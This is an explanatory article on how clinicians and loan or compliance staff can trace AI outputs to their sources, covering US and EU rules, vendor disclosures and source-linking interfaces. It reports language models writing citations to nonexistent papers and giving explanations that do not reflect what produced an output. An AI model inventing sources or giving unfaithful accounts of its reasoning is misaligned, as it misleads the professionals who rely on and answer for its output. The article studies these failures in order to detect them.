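# How clinicians and finance professionals can audit AI reasoning: tracing a model's conclusions and data to their sources

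## What can be traced, and why it is hard without programming

Auditing an AI system's reasoning means tracing an output, such as a sentence in a patient summary or a recommendation to refuse a loan, back to the documents, data and computation behind it. Engineers do this with code, but most of the doctors, nurses, loan officers, financial analysts and compliance staff who act on the output and answer for it cannot. These domain experts know the subject of a decision but do not program or build models. They need provenance, the record of where a piece of data or a statement came from and what happened to it on the way.

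The law gives some weight to professionals being able to trace a model's conclusions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give "specific and accurate reasons" when they refuse credit, according to *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a review by CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a practical demand for tools that non-engineers can use in *LLM-FACETS*, a paper on a checking tool for non-programmers. The professions were slow to learn about explainable AI, the research field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. In November 2019, only 25 percent of the 1,063 accountants who answered the survey in ACCA's *Explainable AI* (2020) had heard of it.

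### Two cases

In the first of two invented cases, a physician has ten minutes before she sees a 74-year-old woman with heart failure. The hospital's software has condensed six years of notes, letters and test results into one page of about forty statements. The page lists the patient's ejection fraction (the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) as 35 percent. According to the page, the patient stopped taking spironolactone in March because her potassium had risen. The page also recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of drug first used for diabetes, with a link to a heart-failure guideline.

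A loan officer at a bank opens an application for a $25,000 loan. The screen shows a recommendation to decline and an estimated 14 percent chance of default, above the bank's limit of 10 percent. Below that, a language model has written a short paragraph giving a high debt-to-income ratio as the main reason. The officer can sign the refusal or override the recommendation, but either way the applicant or an auditor may ask him to explain the decision.

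### How a score and a sentence come about

The 14 percent comes from a scoring model. Its developers took records of past loans, each with the facts known at the time of application and the eventual outcome, and ran a program that adjusted numerical weights until the model's estimates fitted the outcomes. Nobody wrote a rule for how debt should affect the estimate. For a new applicant, the model combines the inputs with those weights and returns a number. The recommendation depends on whether that number is above or below the bank's limit.

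ACCA, a global body for accountants, gives a simplified example in which a company trains a model to flag suspicious transactions. Many of the suspicious transactions in the training data were entered outside office hours, so the model gives the time of entry a high weight. When the company applies the model to all its transactions, the model flags many legitimate ones, because the training data covered only the core full-time staff and left out the company's shift workers.

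A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, written p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). The software selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Lucas and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over a passage as a rough measure of the model's confidence, and treat a low average as a sign that the model is more likely to have invented something. But the measure only reflects how probable the wording is, so "ejection fraction 35 percent" can be a very probable phrase in a heart-failure summary and still be wrong for the patient.

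Training of this kind favours text that is plausible in its context, and developers then add further training to improve accuracy. The resulting text reads well, which is part of the hazard, because readers cannot infer accuracy from fluency. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites an inpatient study by Williams and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were more concise and coherent than physicians' summaries but were less comprehensive and contained more errors. That model is now several generations old, and the error rate will have changed since then.

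With retrieval, software searches a collection, such as the patient's record or a library of guidelines, for passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input before it starts writing. The system can keep a list of these passages for an auditor to inspect. But the model isn't forced to use them, and the weights from training still influence every token. So if the model gives the wrong ejection fraction, the search may have missed the latest heart scan, or it may have found the scan and the model wrote a different number anyway.

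### Four questions

A domain expert can put four questions to either system.

| Question | What a complete answer would contain | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Which document does this statement rest on? | The exact passage, table cell or entry, its date and author, and any copying or conversion before it reached the model | The hospital or bank holds the documents; the vendor usually holds the list of passages retrieved |
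| Which inputs moved this score? | The values the model received for this case, how far each raised or lowered the score and against what comparison, and which changes would reverse the result | The hospital or bank holds the values; the vendor often holds the model, which someone has to run to get the rest |
| What reasoning led here? | The instructions and text given to the model, every search or tool call, and the computation that turned these into the output | The vendor holds instructions and logs; the model developer holds the internals |
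| What was the model trained on? | Sources, dates, the people or loans covered, known gaps, and ideally the examples on which this output depends | The model developer, or the bank if it trained the score on its own loans |

Three organisations probably hold the information the physician needs: the hospital, the vendor that licenses the summary tool to it, and the developer that rents the language model to the vendor. The hospital has no contract with the developer. The loan officer may be better placed, since some banks build their own scoring models.

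The questions about inputs and training data are older than the one about documents. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and sorted what users wanted to know into nine categories, including why a case received its prediction, what would change it, how well the system performed and what data it had learned from. Users asked about the training data's source, sample size, missing data and possible bias, and whether it included critical subgroups. The researchers built the list for models that make predictions, so none of the categories covers which document a sentence came from, a question that became pressing when models began producing prose.

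Answering one question seldom answers another. In ACCA's example, analyzing the inputs would show that the time of entry drove the flags, but an auditor would need the record of the training data to see that shift workers were missing from that data.

A model's reasoning is the hardest thing to trace. Many language models now write out steps before they reply, and a vendor can provide that text. The developer also has the weights and intermediate numbers that produced the text, but no one can read them as a list of reasons.

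### Support and faithfulness

A source supports a statement if a careful reader of the source would accept the statement as true. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. An output can easily have a supporting source but an unfaithful explanation, or the reverse.

Suppose the physician follows the link and finds that the guideline does recommend SGLT2 inhibitors for patients like hers. The model may still have drawn the recommendation from a two-year-old letter in the record, in which a cardiologist proposed the same drug, or from the many similar texts in its training data, and added the link afterwards. This may not harm the current patient, since the advice is sound. It becomes harmful if the physician concludes from the link that the system works by applying guidelines, and so relies on it to catch the guideline's exceptions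 in the next patient.

If the figure of 35 percent came from the linked scan report, the link is faithful, even if the report is four years old. But a careful reader would not accept a report that old as evidence of her heart function today.

In lending, the gap has legal consequences. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio may well be high, and the bank's policy may allow refusal on that ground, so the paragraph on the loan officer's screen has support. But the language model that wrote it is separate from the scoring model and may have received only the application and the outcome. If the applicant's zip code accounted for most of the increase in the score, debt is not an accurate reason for the refusal. CFA Institute lists zip codes among the inputs that can stand in for socioeconomic status.

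Vendors' vocabulary blurs the distinction. A common measure called "faithfulness", which Lucas and colleagues include in their tool, splits an answer into single claims and checks each against the retrieved text. This measures support, as defined above, so a high score quoted by a vendor doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

Users notice when a retrieved passage doesn't explain an answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a small test in which eight people checked language-model answers alongside different kinds of source text. They rated passages from an ordinary retrieval system 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness. One objected that the passage "looks more like a search result than provenance", since provenance should explain why the system gave its answer. When the passages were not enough, participants often went back to keyword search.

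### Why the answers are hard to get

Much of the difficulty lies in the tools' output. Lucas and colleagues point out that Ragas and DeepEval, two widely used libraries for checking language-model answers, require users to install a Python environment and write scripts. Their own tool runs in a browser instead. They have verified that it computes its 18 measures correctly, but that doesn't show whether a compliance officer would interpret them correctly. Finance has the same problem. CFA Institute found that most explanation tools serve technical users, and the worked example accompanying its review is a Python repository.

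When the output is a chart, reading it takes more skill than it appears to. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people who should have found this easy. They gave each of eleven data scientists at a large technology company 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two explanation tools. One tool was SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory (Shapley values) to divide a prediction among the inputs. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can look at the curves directly.

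The researchers had planted six problems in the data. In one, they replaced the true age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, to imitate carelessly filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Four of the eleven participants caught this problem. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

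In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 54.6 percent did not understand it at all. Some respondents saw charts with scrambled labels that showed the least important inputs as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it just as ready for deployment.

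That has since changed, but a follow-up suggests that training in the field has not solved the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists work with SHAP. The novices took its charts as ground truth. The experts were warier and tended to underuse it, and several could not work out how it calculates its values; one wondered whether a figure of minus 0.86 was a slope. The novices scored slightly higher on ten comprehension questions (80.9 percent against 74.2), a small gap for groups of 11 and 12. Neither study included a clinician or a loan officer, whose knowledge of the subject might help them see that nothing special happens to incomes at 38. They would still face an axis labelled "Score" or "Shap value", which does not explain what the numbers mean.

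Some banks could avoid part of this by choosing a simpler model. In Kaur and colleagues' census data, the additive model was right in 90.7 percent of test cases and the more opaque one in 90.4 percent, although ACCA presents accuracy and explainability as a trade-off. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately. This is only one dataset, but like loan application data, it has a row for each person and columns of facts about them.

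Clinicians' ratings are a weak guide to which format works. In a pilot described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists gave SHAP's overview charts 4.5 out of 5, and gave 4.2 to plain statements of how much a given fall in cholesterol would lower the risk. They gave 3.1 to LIME, another method of dividing a score among inputs, with the complaint that it was too technical for routine use. The pilot measured what the clinicians liked rather than what they understood, and Kaur's data scientists were confident about charts they misread.

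Many explanations also describe how the model works, which helps an engineer repair it, when a physician wants to know whether to believe the model's number and what to do about the patient. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes a process that starts with users' questions. Designers first collect the questions and users' reasons for asking them, then group and rank the questions. Next, designers and engineers match each group with a technique that can answer it, build a prototype and test it against the users' reasons.

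The researchers tried the process on a system that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, and five asked about the training data, which surprised the researchers. Four asked about performance, but never in terms of the standard statistics. They wanted to know which patients the system might do worse on. The first prototype listed the factors whose removal would most lower the risk, including past emergency visits, which doctors cannot change. One participant had already warned against such advice, saying that she couldn't start "calling everyone born in July". The engineers' revised version excluded unchangeable factors and linked the rest to actions, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine. The case demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence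 for its results, because four of the nine participants worked with the company and the researchers withheld the final system and its last round of testing as proprietary.

Health professionals interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* all wanted to understand how a system reached a specific decision, but none needed the full technical detail. An AI expert in the same study disagreed, saying clinicians care far more about proof of benefit than about explanations. The physicians in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted the reasoning mainly when the AI's conclusion differed from their own. A nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said a system that assigns beds needs to explain less than one that distinguishes pneumonia from chronic lung disease. These interviews suggest that physicians will audit selectively, when they disagree with the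 AI or the stakes are high. They would then miss wrong outputs that match their first impressions.

There is less evidence on finance staff. CFA Institute matches explanations to the job duties of six groups. For example, compliance officers need traceable documentation, and risk managers need stress tests. Loan officers have no group of their own, although they have to explain refusals to customers.

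Even a well-chosen question may go unanswered. In the 2020 IBM interviews, designers described pressure to protect proprietary data, and legal and marketing worries about exposing the algorithm. About two thirds of their products came with some description of the data or algorithm, and only 37.5 percent explained individual decisions. Lucas and colleagues stress that European data protection law requires a hospital to have a formal processing agreement with an outside checking service before sending it records.

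The data has usually passed through several systems before a model receives it. A scan result may travel from the heart laboratory's software to the hospital record, then into a discharge letter, and from there into the summary. A bank may take income from a payroll service and debts from a credit bureau, and fill a blank field with an average. A tool that explains the score starts from the values the model received. If the bank's software has entered 38 for a missing age, the chart will show the effect of being 38 but not that the age was missing. Finding that out means going back to the application form.

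Lack of time also makes tracing difficult. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of the quotations that language models attach to clinical answers, was motivated by the concern that professionals may not have time to check outputs against the cited sources. A designer of medical imaging software told Liao and colleagues that every added explanation reduced the smooth integration that doctors valued most. Time remains a problem even when an interface sets each claim beside its evidence, as the one described in *PaperTrail* (2026) does. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated screen kept them from using the checks properly. These researchers had no patients waiting, whereas a physician with ten minutes to check forty statements has an average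 of fifteen seconds for each.

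## What to obtain from the vendor before relying on a system

Before using a vendor's software with its first patient, a hospital needs to know which letters the software searches and what it does when a test result is missing. A physician with fifteen seconds to check each statement has no time to ask. The hospital has the most leverage to get these answers before it signs the contract. The same is true of a bank buying a scoring model. US law gives hospitals and banks little help in getting this information, and hospitals will have even less from 28 December 2026.

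### Records a check depends on

A statement of intended use gives the task, users, and patients or customers the vendor built the system for. A loan-default model built on car loans may rank applicants for a home-improvement loan badly even if its arithmetic is correct. US banking regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

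The list of required inputs should give the unit and source of each one, how recent it must be, and what the software does if it is missing. A loan officer could use this list to find out whether the bank's software fills blank ages with an average.

Validation data are examples used to test the model, separate from the training data. If the two sets overlap, the test results will look better than the model's performance in use. A description of the training data can also show who is missing from it, like the shift workers in ACCA's example.

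Overall results can hide poor results for a subgroup. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 test patients, or 90 percent, but for only 60 of the 100 patients over 70. A physician treating a 74-year-old should then expect accuracy closer to 60 percent, and she can only know this if the vendor breaks the results down by age.

A version history records each change to the model, its instructions and the library it searches. The developer of the underlying language model may also change it without the hospital's knowledge. Someone investigating a March refusal in October needs to know which version was running in March.

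Unlike those records, which describe the system in general, a stored log shows the values or passages the model received in a particular case, the instructions, the version, the output and the time. Nobody can reliably recreate this information later, because the patient's record grows, the vendor updates the software, and a language model can produce different wording from the same input.

Developers often describe a model in a model card, a short document that gives its intended use, data, test results and known limits. A similar document for a dataset, often called a datasheet, covers who collected the data and why, what each row represents, which groups are missing, and how the data was cleaned and labelled. The developer usually writes both, so a hospital or bank should test the claims in them. Neither document covers individual cases.

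### FDA guidance on clinical decision support

US law treats much medical software as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Congress excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets them. Under the first three, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work from ordinary medical information such as a laboratory result or a guideline, and must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgement.

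Criterion 4, the last condition, concerns auditing directly. The vendor must intend the software to let a professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. FDA makes four recommendations for meeting it:

- (a) The software or its labelling should give the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients.
- (b) It should identify the required medical inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need.
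- (c) It should describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach (such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning), the data, and the results of clinical studies. A clinician should be able to judge whether the data represents her own patients, and to see the groups for which performance is untested or varies widely.
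- (d) The output itself should show relevant facts about the individual patient and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

In one FDA example, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The vendor names the practice guidelines used to create the list and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each option. The software also indicates whether any information it expected from the record was missing. In another example, software ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The clinician gets the full study reports, a brief summary of each study's strength (such as the number of patients and whether the researchers randomized them), and the studies that best match the patient.

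For the woman with heart failure, recommendation (d) would be the most useful. If the software called for a heart scan from the past year and found only one from four years ago, the page could show this to the physician. The FDA wants the background information in plain language even if the software is proprietary. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts most relevant to the decision first.

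Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails Criterion 4 however good its documentation, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which grows when people must act urgently and may lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. A tool that fails the criterion remains under FDA's oversight as a device but isn't banned. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but it would still focus its oversight on the same software if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

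The physician's decision is probably not time-critical by this test, since a long-term heart-failure drug can usually wait a day, but she still has only ten minutes. FDA's examples of software that meets Criterion 4 all assume a user with enough time and training to understand the underlying evidence, and a busy clinic may not give her that time.

FDA's guidance is nonbinding, so a vendor may satisfy Criterion 4 of the statute in some other way, but software that fails the criterion remains a device. The guidance also doesn't give a hospital any right to the documents. The hospital can ask how the product meets Criterion 4, and a vendor that claims its product is not a device should have an answer ready. That answer may not include a stored log of each case, which is not among FDA's four recommendations.

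### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

Developers have had a firmer duty to disclose information about AI tools inside hospital record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for these systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC's HTI-1 rule gave developers until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes", which are facts about the origin and design of a decision support tool.

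HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of the details to obtain. They include the tool's developer, funder, release and revision dates, and bibliographic citation, as well as its intended and out-of-scope uses, its output, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data or social factors affecting health. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The law firm Hooper Lundy also lists the process for ensuring fairness, external validation, numerical measures of performance, and the schedule for maintenance and updates. The rule also required developers to manage the risks of predictive tools.

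According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), ONC calls the source attributes its "AI model card" requirements. They applied to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of certified software, so the rule may never have covered the heart-failure summary tool if the hospital bought it separately.

The HTI-5 rule removes these duties from 28 December 2026. ONC proposed it in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025 and published the final version on 28 October 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria. After more than 6,400 public comments, ONC removed only 14, but it kept the proposed cuts to AI disclosure. The National Law Review (2026) identifies the deleted parts of section 170.315(b)(11) as paragraph (iv), on supporting source attributes, paragraph (v), on accessing and changing them, and paragraph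 (vi), on risk management. The rule also removes a related requirement in section 170.402(b)(4).

In the proposal, the government cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. For the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports of low engagement among clinical users. In a Federal Register passage quoted in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC also argues that developers will have more time for providers' specific needs and that easier certification will increase competition.

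The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) summarizes the objection from hospitals and clinicians that, without standardized disclosures, the work of vetting AI shifts to healthcare providers.

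ONC's evidence addresses only part of this objection. When it introduced the source attributes, ONC expected them to help individual clinicians and also organisations "during procurement, implementation, and analysis", as quoted by Hooper Lundy. A clinician with a patient waiting may well never open the page, but the hospital's purchasing committee might read it once before choosing the product. Low engagement at the bedside is therefore weak evidence about the page's value in purchasing.

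Hospitals also still have duties that the disclosures helped them meet. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) described the information as useful for complying with the ban on discrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools. A hospital that wants to check a tool for discrimination in 2027 will need the developer to agree to provide that information.

Some commenters feared that developers would bring back removed functions as paid extras. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and may now be able to see the price of each. Its analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings instead of cutting prices. A hospital can save a copy of the source attributes before 28 December, though the copy will go out of date as the developer changes the tool. ONC may revisit AI oversight in a later rule.

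### Guidance for banks and their examiners

The loan officer's screen combines two kinds of model, and the main federal guidance on model risk covers only one of them. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, which would include the model behind the 14 percent chance of default. It excludes generative AI, which would include the language model that wrote the paragraph about debt, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both technologies novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to determine appropriate controls through their own risk management. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model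 risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the questions about AI themselves.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that the vendor of a scoring model may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. The bank or an outside party should validate the model, generally before its first use, and then monitor whether it stays accurate. The bank should document and justify any changes it makes to customize the model.

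One part of this is what the agencies call outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what happened. A bank can do it without seeing any code. If 1,000 approved borrowers each had an estimated 8 percent chance of default, about 80 should default over the period the model covers. If 150 default, the bank has grounds to question the model even if the vendor won't explain how it works. The comparison covers only approved borrowers, though, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

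SR 26-2 is advice to banks, most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for not following it. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC addressed the excluded technologies, generative and agentic AI, in a framework for its examiners. The National Law Review (2026) lists the framework's six pillars as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC divides these into sixteen components, including data governance, testing, documentation and vendor risk. The OCC warns that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that give different outputs to similar prompts, change often or depend on another company's model.

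The framework is a resource for examiners and puts no new requirements on banks. Even so, a bank has a practical reason to prepare for the questions in it. On vendors, the OCC encourages banks to consider:

- how far the vendor's AI agents can reach into the bank's systems and customer data, and whether the bank can see what they do;
- whether the contract makes clear who is responsible for model errors and the resulting harm to customers;
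- whether the vendor must give notice before material changes;
- whether the bank may monitor, test, restrict or end its use of the system.

The OCC also wants human reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what a system does. By that standard, the loan officer's power to override the recommendation is not enough if he receives only a score and a paragraph from a language model that had no information about how the score was calculated.

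Banks must comply with existing law, including the duty to give declined borrowers specific reasons, even if a vendor keeps its model secret. SR 26-2 and the OCC framework are not binding.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. A tool that only summarizes records may fall outside both groups.

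Article 13 requires the provider, the company that places the system on the market, to make the system transparent enough for its professional users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions covering its intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for particular groups and describe the input or training data. These requirements overlap heavily with FDA's recommendations, but they are legal duties that a hospital or bank can cite.

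Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its instructions must explain, where relevant, how the organisation using the system can collect, store and interpret these logs. The law does not list every field an auditor might want, so a compliant log may not contain the passages a language model retrieved.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide this explanation, so it needs enough information from its vendor to do so. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which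 include creditworthiness checks and emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the postponement in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

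### A request list for the hospital and the bank

The lists below apply these rules to the two invented cases. "Recommended" means FDA or the banking agencies advise it. "Contract" means the hospital or bank has to negotiate for it. The EU column assumes a high-risk system and shows the legal position once the postponed duties apply. Until 28 December 2026, US law also requires the summary tool's developer to disclose its intended use, training data and revision dates if the tool came as part of certified record software.

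If a vendor won't agree to everything, the log is the item to insist on, because a hospital can ask for a better model card next year but cannot recover a log that the software never stored. The contract should say how long the vendor keeps the logs and require that staff can read them on a screen without writing code.

**For the hospital's summary tool**

| Request | United States | European Union |
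|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients, with known limits | Recommended | Required |
| Types of record the software reads, how recent they must be, and how it handles gaps | Recommended | Required where appropriate |
| A notice on the page when an expected item, such as a recent heart scan, is missing | Recommended | Contract |
| Description of the training and validation data | Recommended | Required where appropriate |
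| Study results for older women with heart failure | Recommended | Required where appropriate |
| Date or version of each guideline in the library | Recommended | Contract |
| History of changes to the model, instructions and library, with notice before each change | Contract | Mostly contract |
| Log of each summary: passages retrieved, instructions, model version and output | Contract | Event log required; other contents by contract |
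| Permission to run the hospital's own test cases | Contract | Contract |

**For the bank's loan system**

| Request | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the scoring model, and the loans and applicants it was built for | Recommended | Required |
| Design and development data, including how the model handles blank fields | Recommended | Required where appropriate |
| Accuracy of the default estimates | Recommended | Required |
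| Accuracy for different groups of applicants | Contract | Required where appropriate |
| Reasons for each refusal, taken from the scoring model itself | Law requires the bank to give reasons; it needs a contract to get them from the vendor | Bank owes the applicant an explanation; contract for the vendor's help |
| Log of what the language model received before it wrote its paragraph | Contract | Event log required; other contents by contract |
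| Notice before material changes | Contract; OCC examiners may ask about it | Mostly contract |
| Right to monitor, test, restrict or stop using the system | Contract; OCC examiners may ask about it | Contract |
| Responsibility for model errors and harm to customers | Contract; OCC examiners may ask about it | Contract |

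## Checking a statement against the patient record or the cited study

A good contract lets the hospital look up what the summary tool retrieved for any past case, but during the visit the physician has only the page of forty statements and its source links. Clicking on "ejection fraction 35 percent" may open the scan report that the figure came from or a document that merely resembles the statement, depending on how the software makes its links.

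### Three ways to make a source link

In some systems the language model writes citations the same way it writes the rest of its text, so it can produce a well-formed reference to an article that doesn't exist. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, put clinical questions to GPT-4 in spring 2024 and looked up the references in 66 of its answers. They could confirm only 60 of the 162 references (37 percent) as real. They had not asked for references, and the model wrote them from its training alone.

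Later models still make such errors. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested chatbots on questions about surgery for a birth defect. Reviewers could not find 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations, and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it. All 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a search assistant for clinicians, led to real publications, but the reviewers classified citations only by whether the publications existed.

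A system with retrieval can instead record where its search found each passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that such software usually divides the source texts into chunks. If each chunk is stored with the name and date of its document, the system can attach that document to the answer, so the physician at least gets a real source. But the model often still has to decide which chunk belongs to which sentence, and it can choose wrongly.

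The third method is to match sources to the summary after it is written. Software searches the documents for a passage that resembles each sentence. This works with any language model because it needs only the summary and the documents. The matched passage may support the statement well, but the match doesn't show where the model got the statement.

### How a click-to-inspect interface works

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, combined the last two methods. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in their summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolled to one highlighted sentence. The system keeps track of which note each summary sentence came from, and then finds the matching sentence within that note in five steps:

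1. **Splitting.** The software cuts the note at line breaks, bullets, dashes and wide gaps, then divides the pieces into sentences.
2. **Embedding.** A small language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
3. **Comparing.** The software calculates the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and every sentence in the note. For two lists a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as arrows in space. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two arrows pointing the same way score 1.
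4. **Selecting.** The sentence with the highest score becomes the source.
5. **Labelling.** The software classes the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower. The clinician can click on it either way.

Parambath and colleagues settled on 0.70 after clinicians had reviewed the quality of the matches, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it statistically.

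"Verified" promises too much, because similarity is not support. Suppose the summary and the note contain these sentences:

- Summary: "The patient is taking spironolactone."
- Note: "The patient is not taking spironolactone."

The two sentences share a subject, a drug and nearly all their words, so their similarity would probably be well above 0.70. The software would then class the summary sentence as verified and link it to a sentence that contradicts it. It could also fail to verify a correct statement. Because it doesn't expand abbreviations, a correct statement about the heart's pumping function might score poorly against a note that contains only "LVEF 35".

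Splitting can also remove context. If a note has the heading "Stopped at last visit" with "spironolactone 25 mg" on the next line, the software treats them as separate fragments and may highlight only the drug and dose. The physician has to read the line above to learn that the patient no longer takes the drug.

The interface shows one source sentence for each statement, even when the statement draws on several. For "stopped spironolactone in March because her potassium had risen", it might highlight the sentence about stopping the drug but not the one about potassium. It also searches only the original note, so it would not show a June letter in which a cardiologist restarted the drug.

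The researchers held half-hour video sessions with 46 clinicians, including medical students, who gave the design an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Participants said that finding the exact line with one click took less effort than searching a long note, and that they wanted to check only selected statements.

The sessions ran from November 2023 to January 2024 and used two synthetic patient charts, which may be tidier than real ones. The paper lists Abstractive Health, which sells record summaries, among its authors' affiliations. More importantly, the researchers did not measure how long checking took or whether participants caught errors. Clinicians may enjoy clicking through to the source and still miss the "not" in "is not taking spironolactone".

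### Checking support with a second model

To detect a contradiction, software has to compare the meaning of a statement with that of its source. A common approach is to split the output into single claims and give each claim, with its source, to a second language model that judges whether the source supports it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge. It may use only the evidence provided, and must answer "not supported" if the evidence does not address the claim, even if it would otherwise judge the claim true. Without this rule, a model trained on many texts about SGLT2 inhibitors and heart failure might approve a citation to an irrelevant paper. The instructions also require the evidence to match the claim's numbers, units and qualifiers.

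*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) adds that evidence from patient records must concern the right patient, the right hospital visit and a consistent period. A judge that follows this rule should reject the scan from four years ago.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a second model to check answers to medical questions. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and checks each statement against the answer's sources. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

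If unsupported statements were spread at random, only about a quarter of answers with four statements would be fully supported (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The actual share was just over half, so unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. A reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

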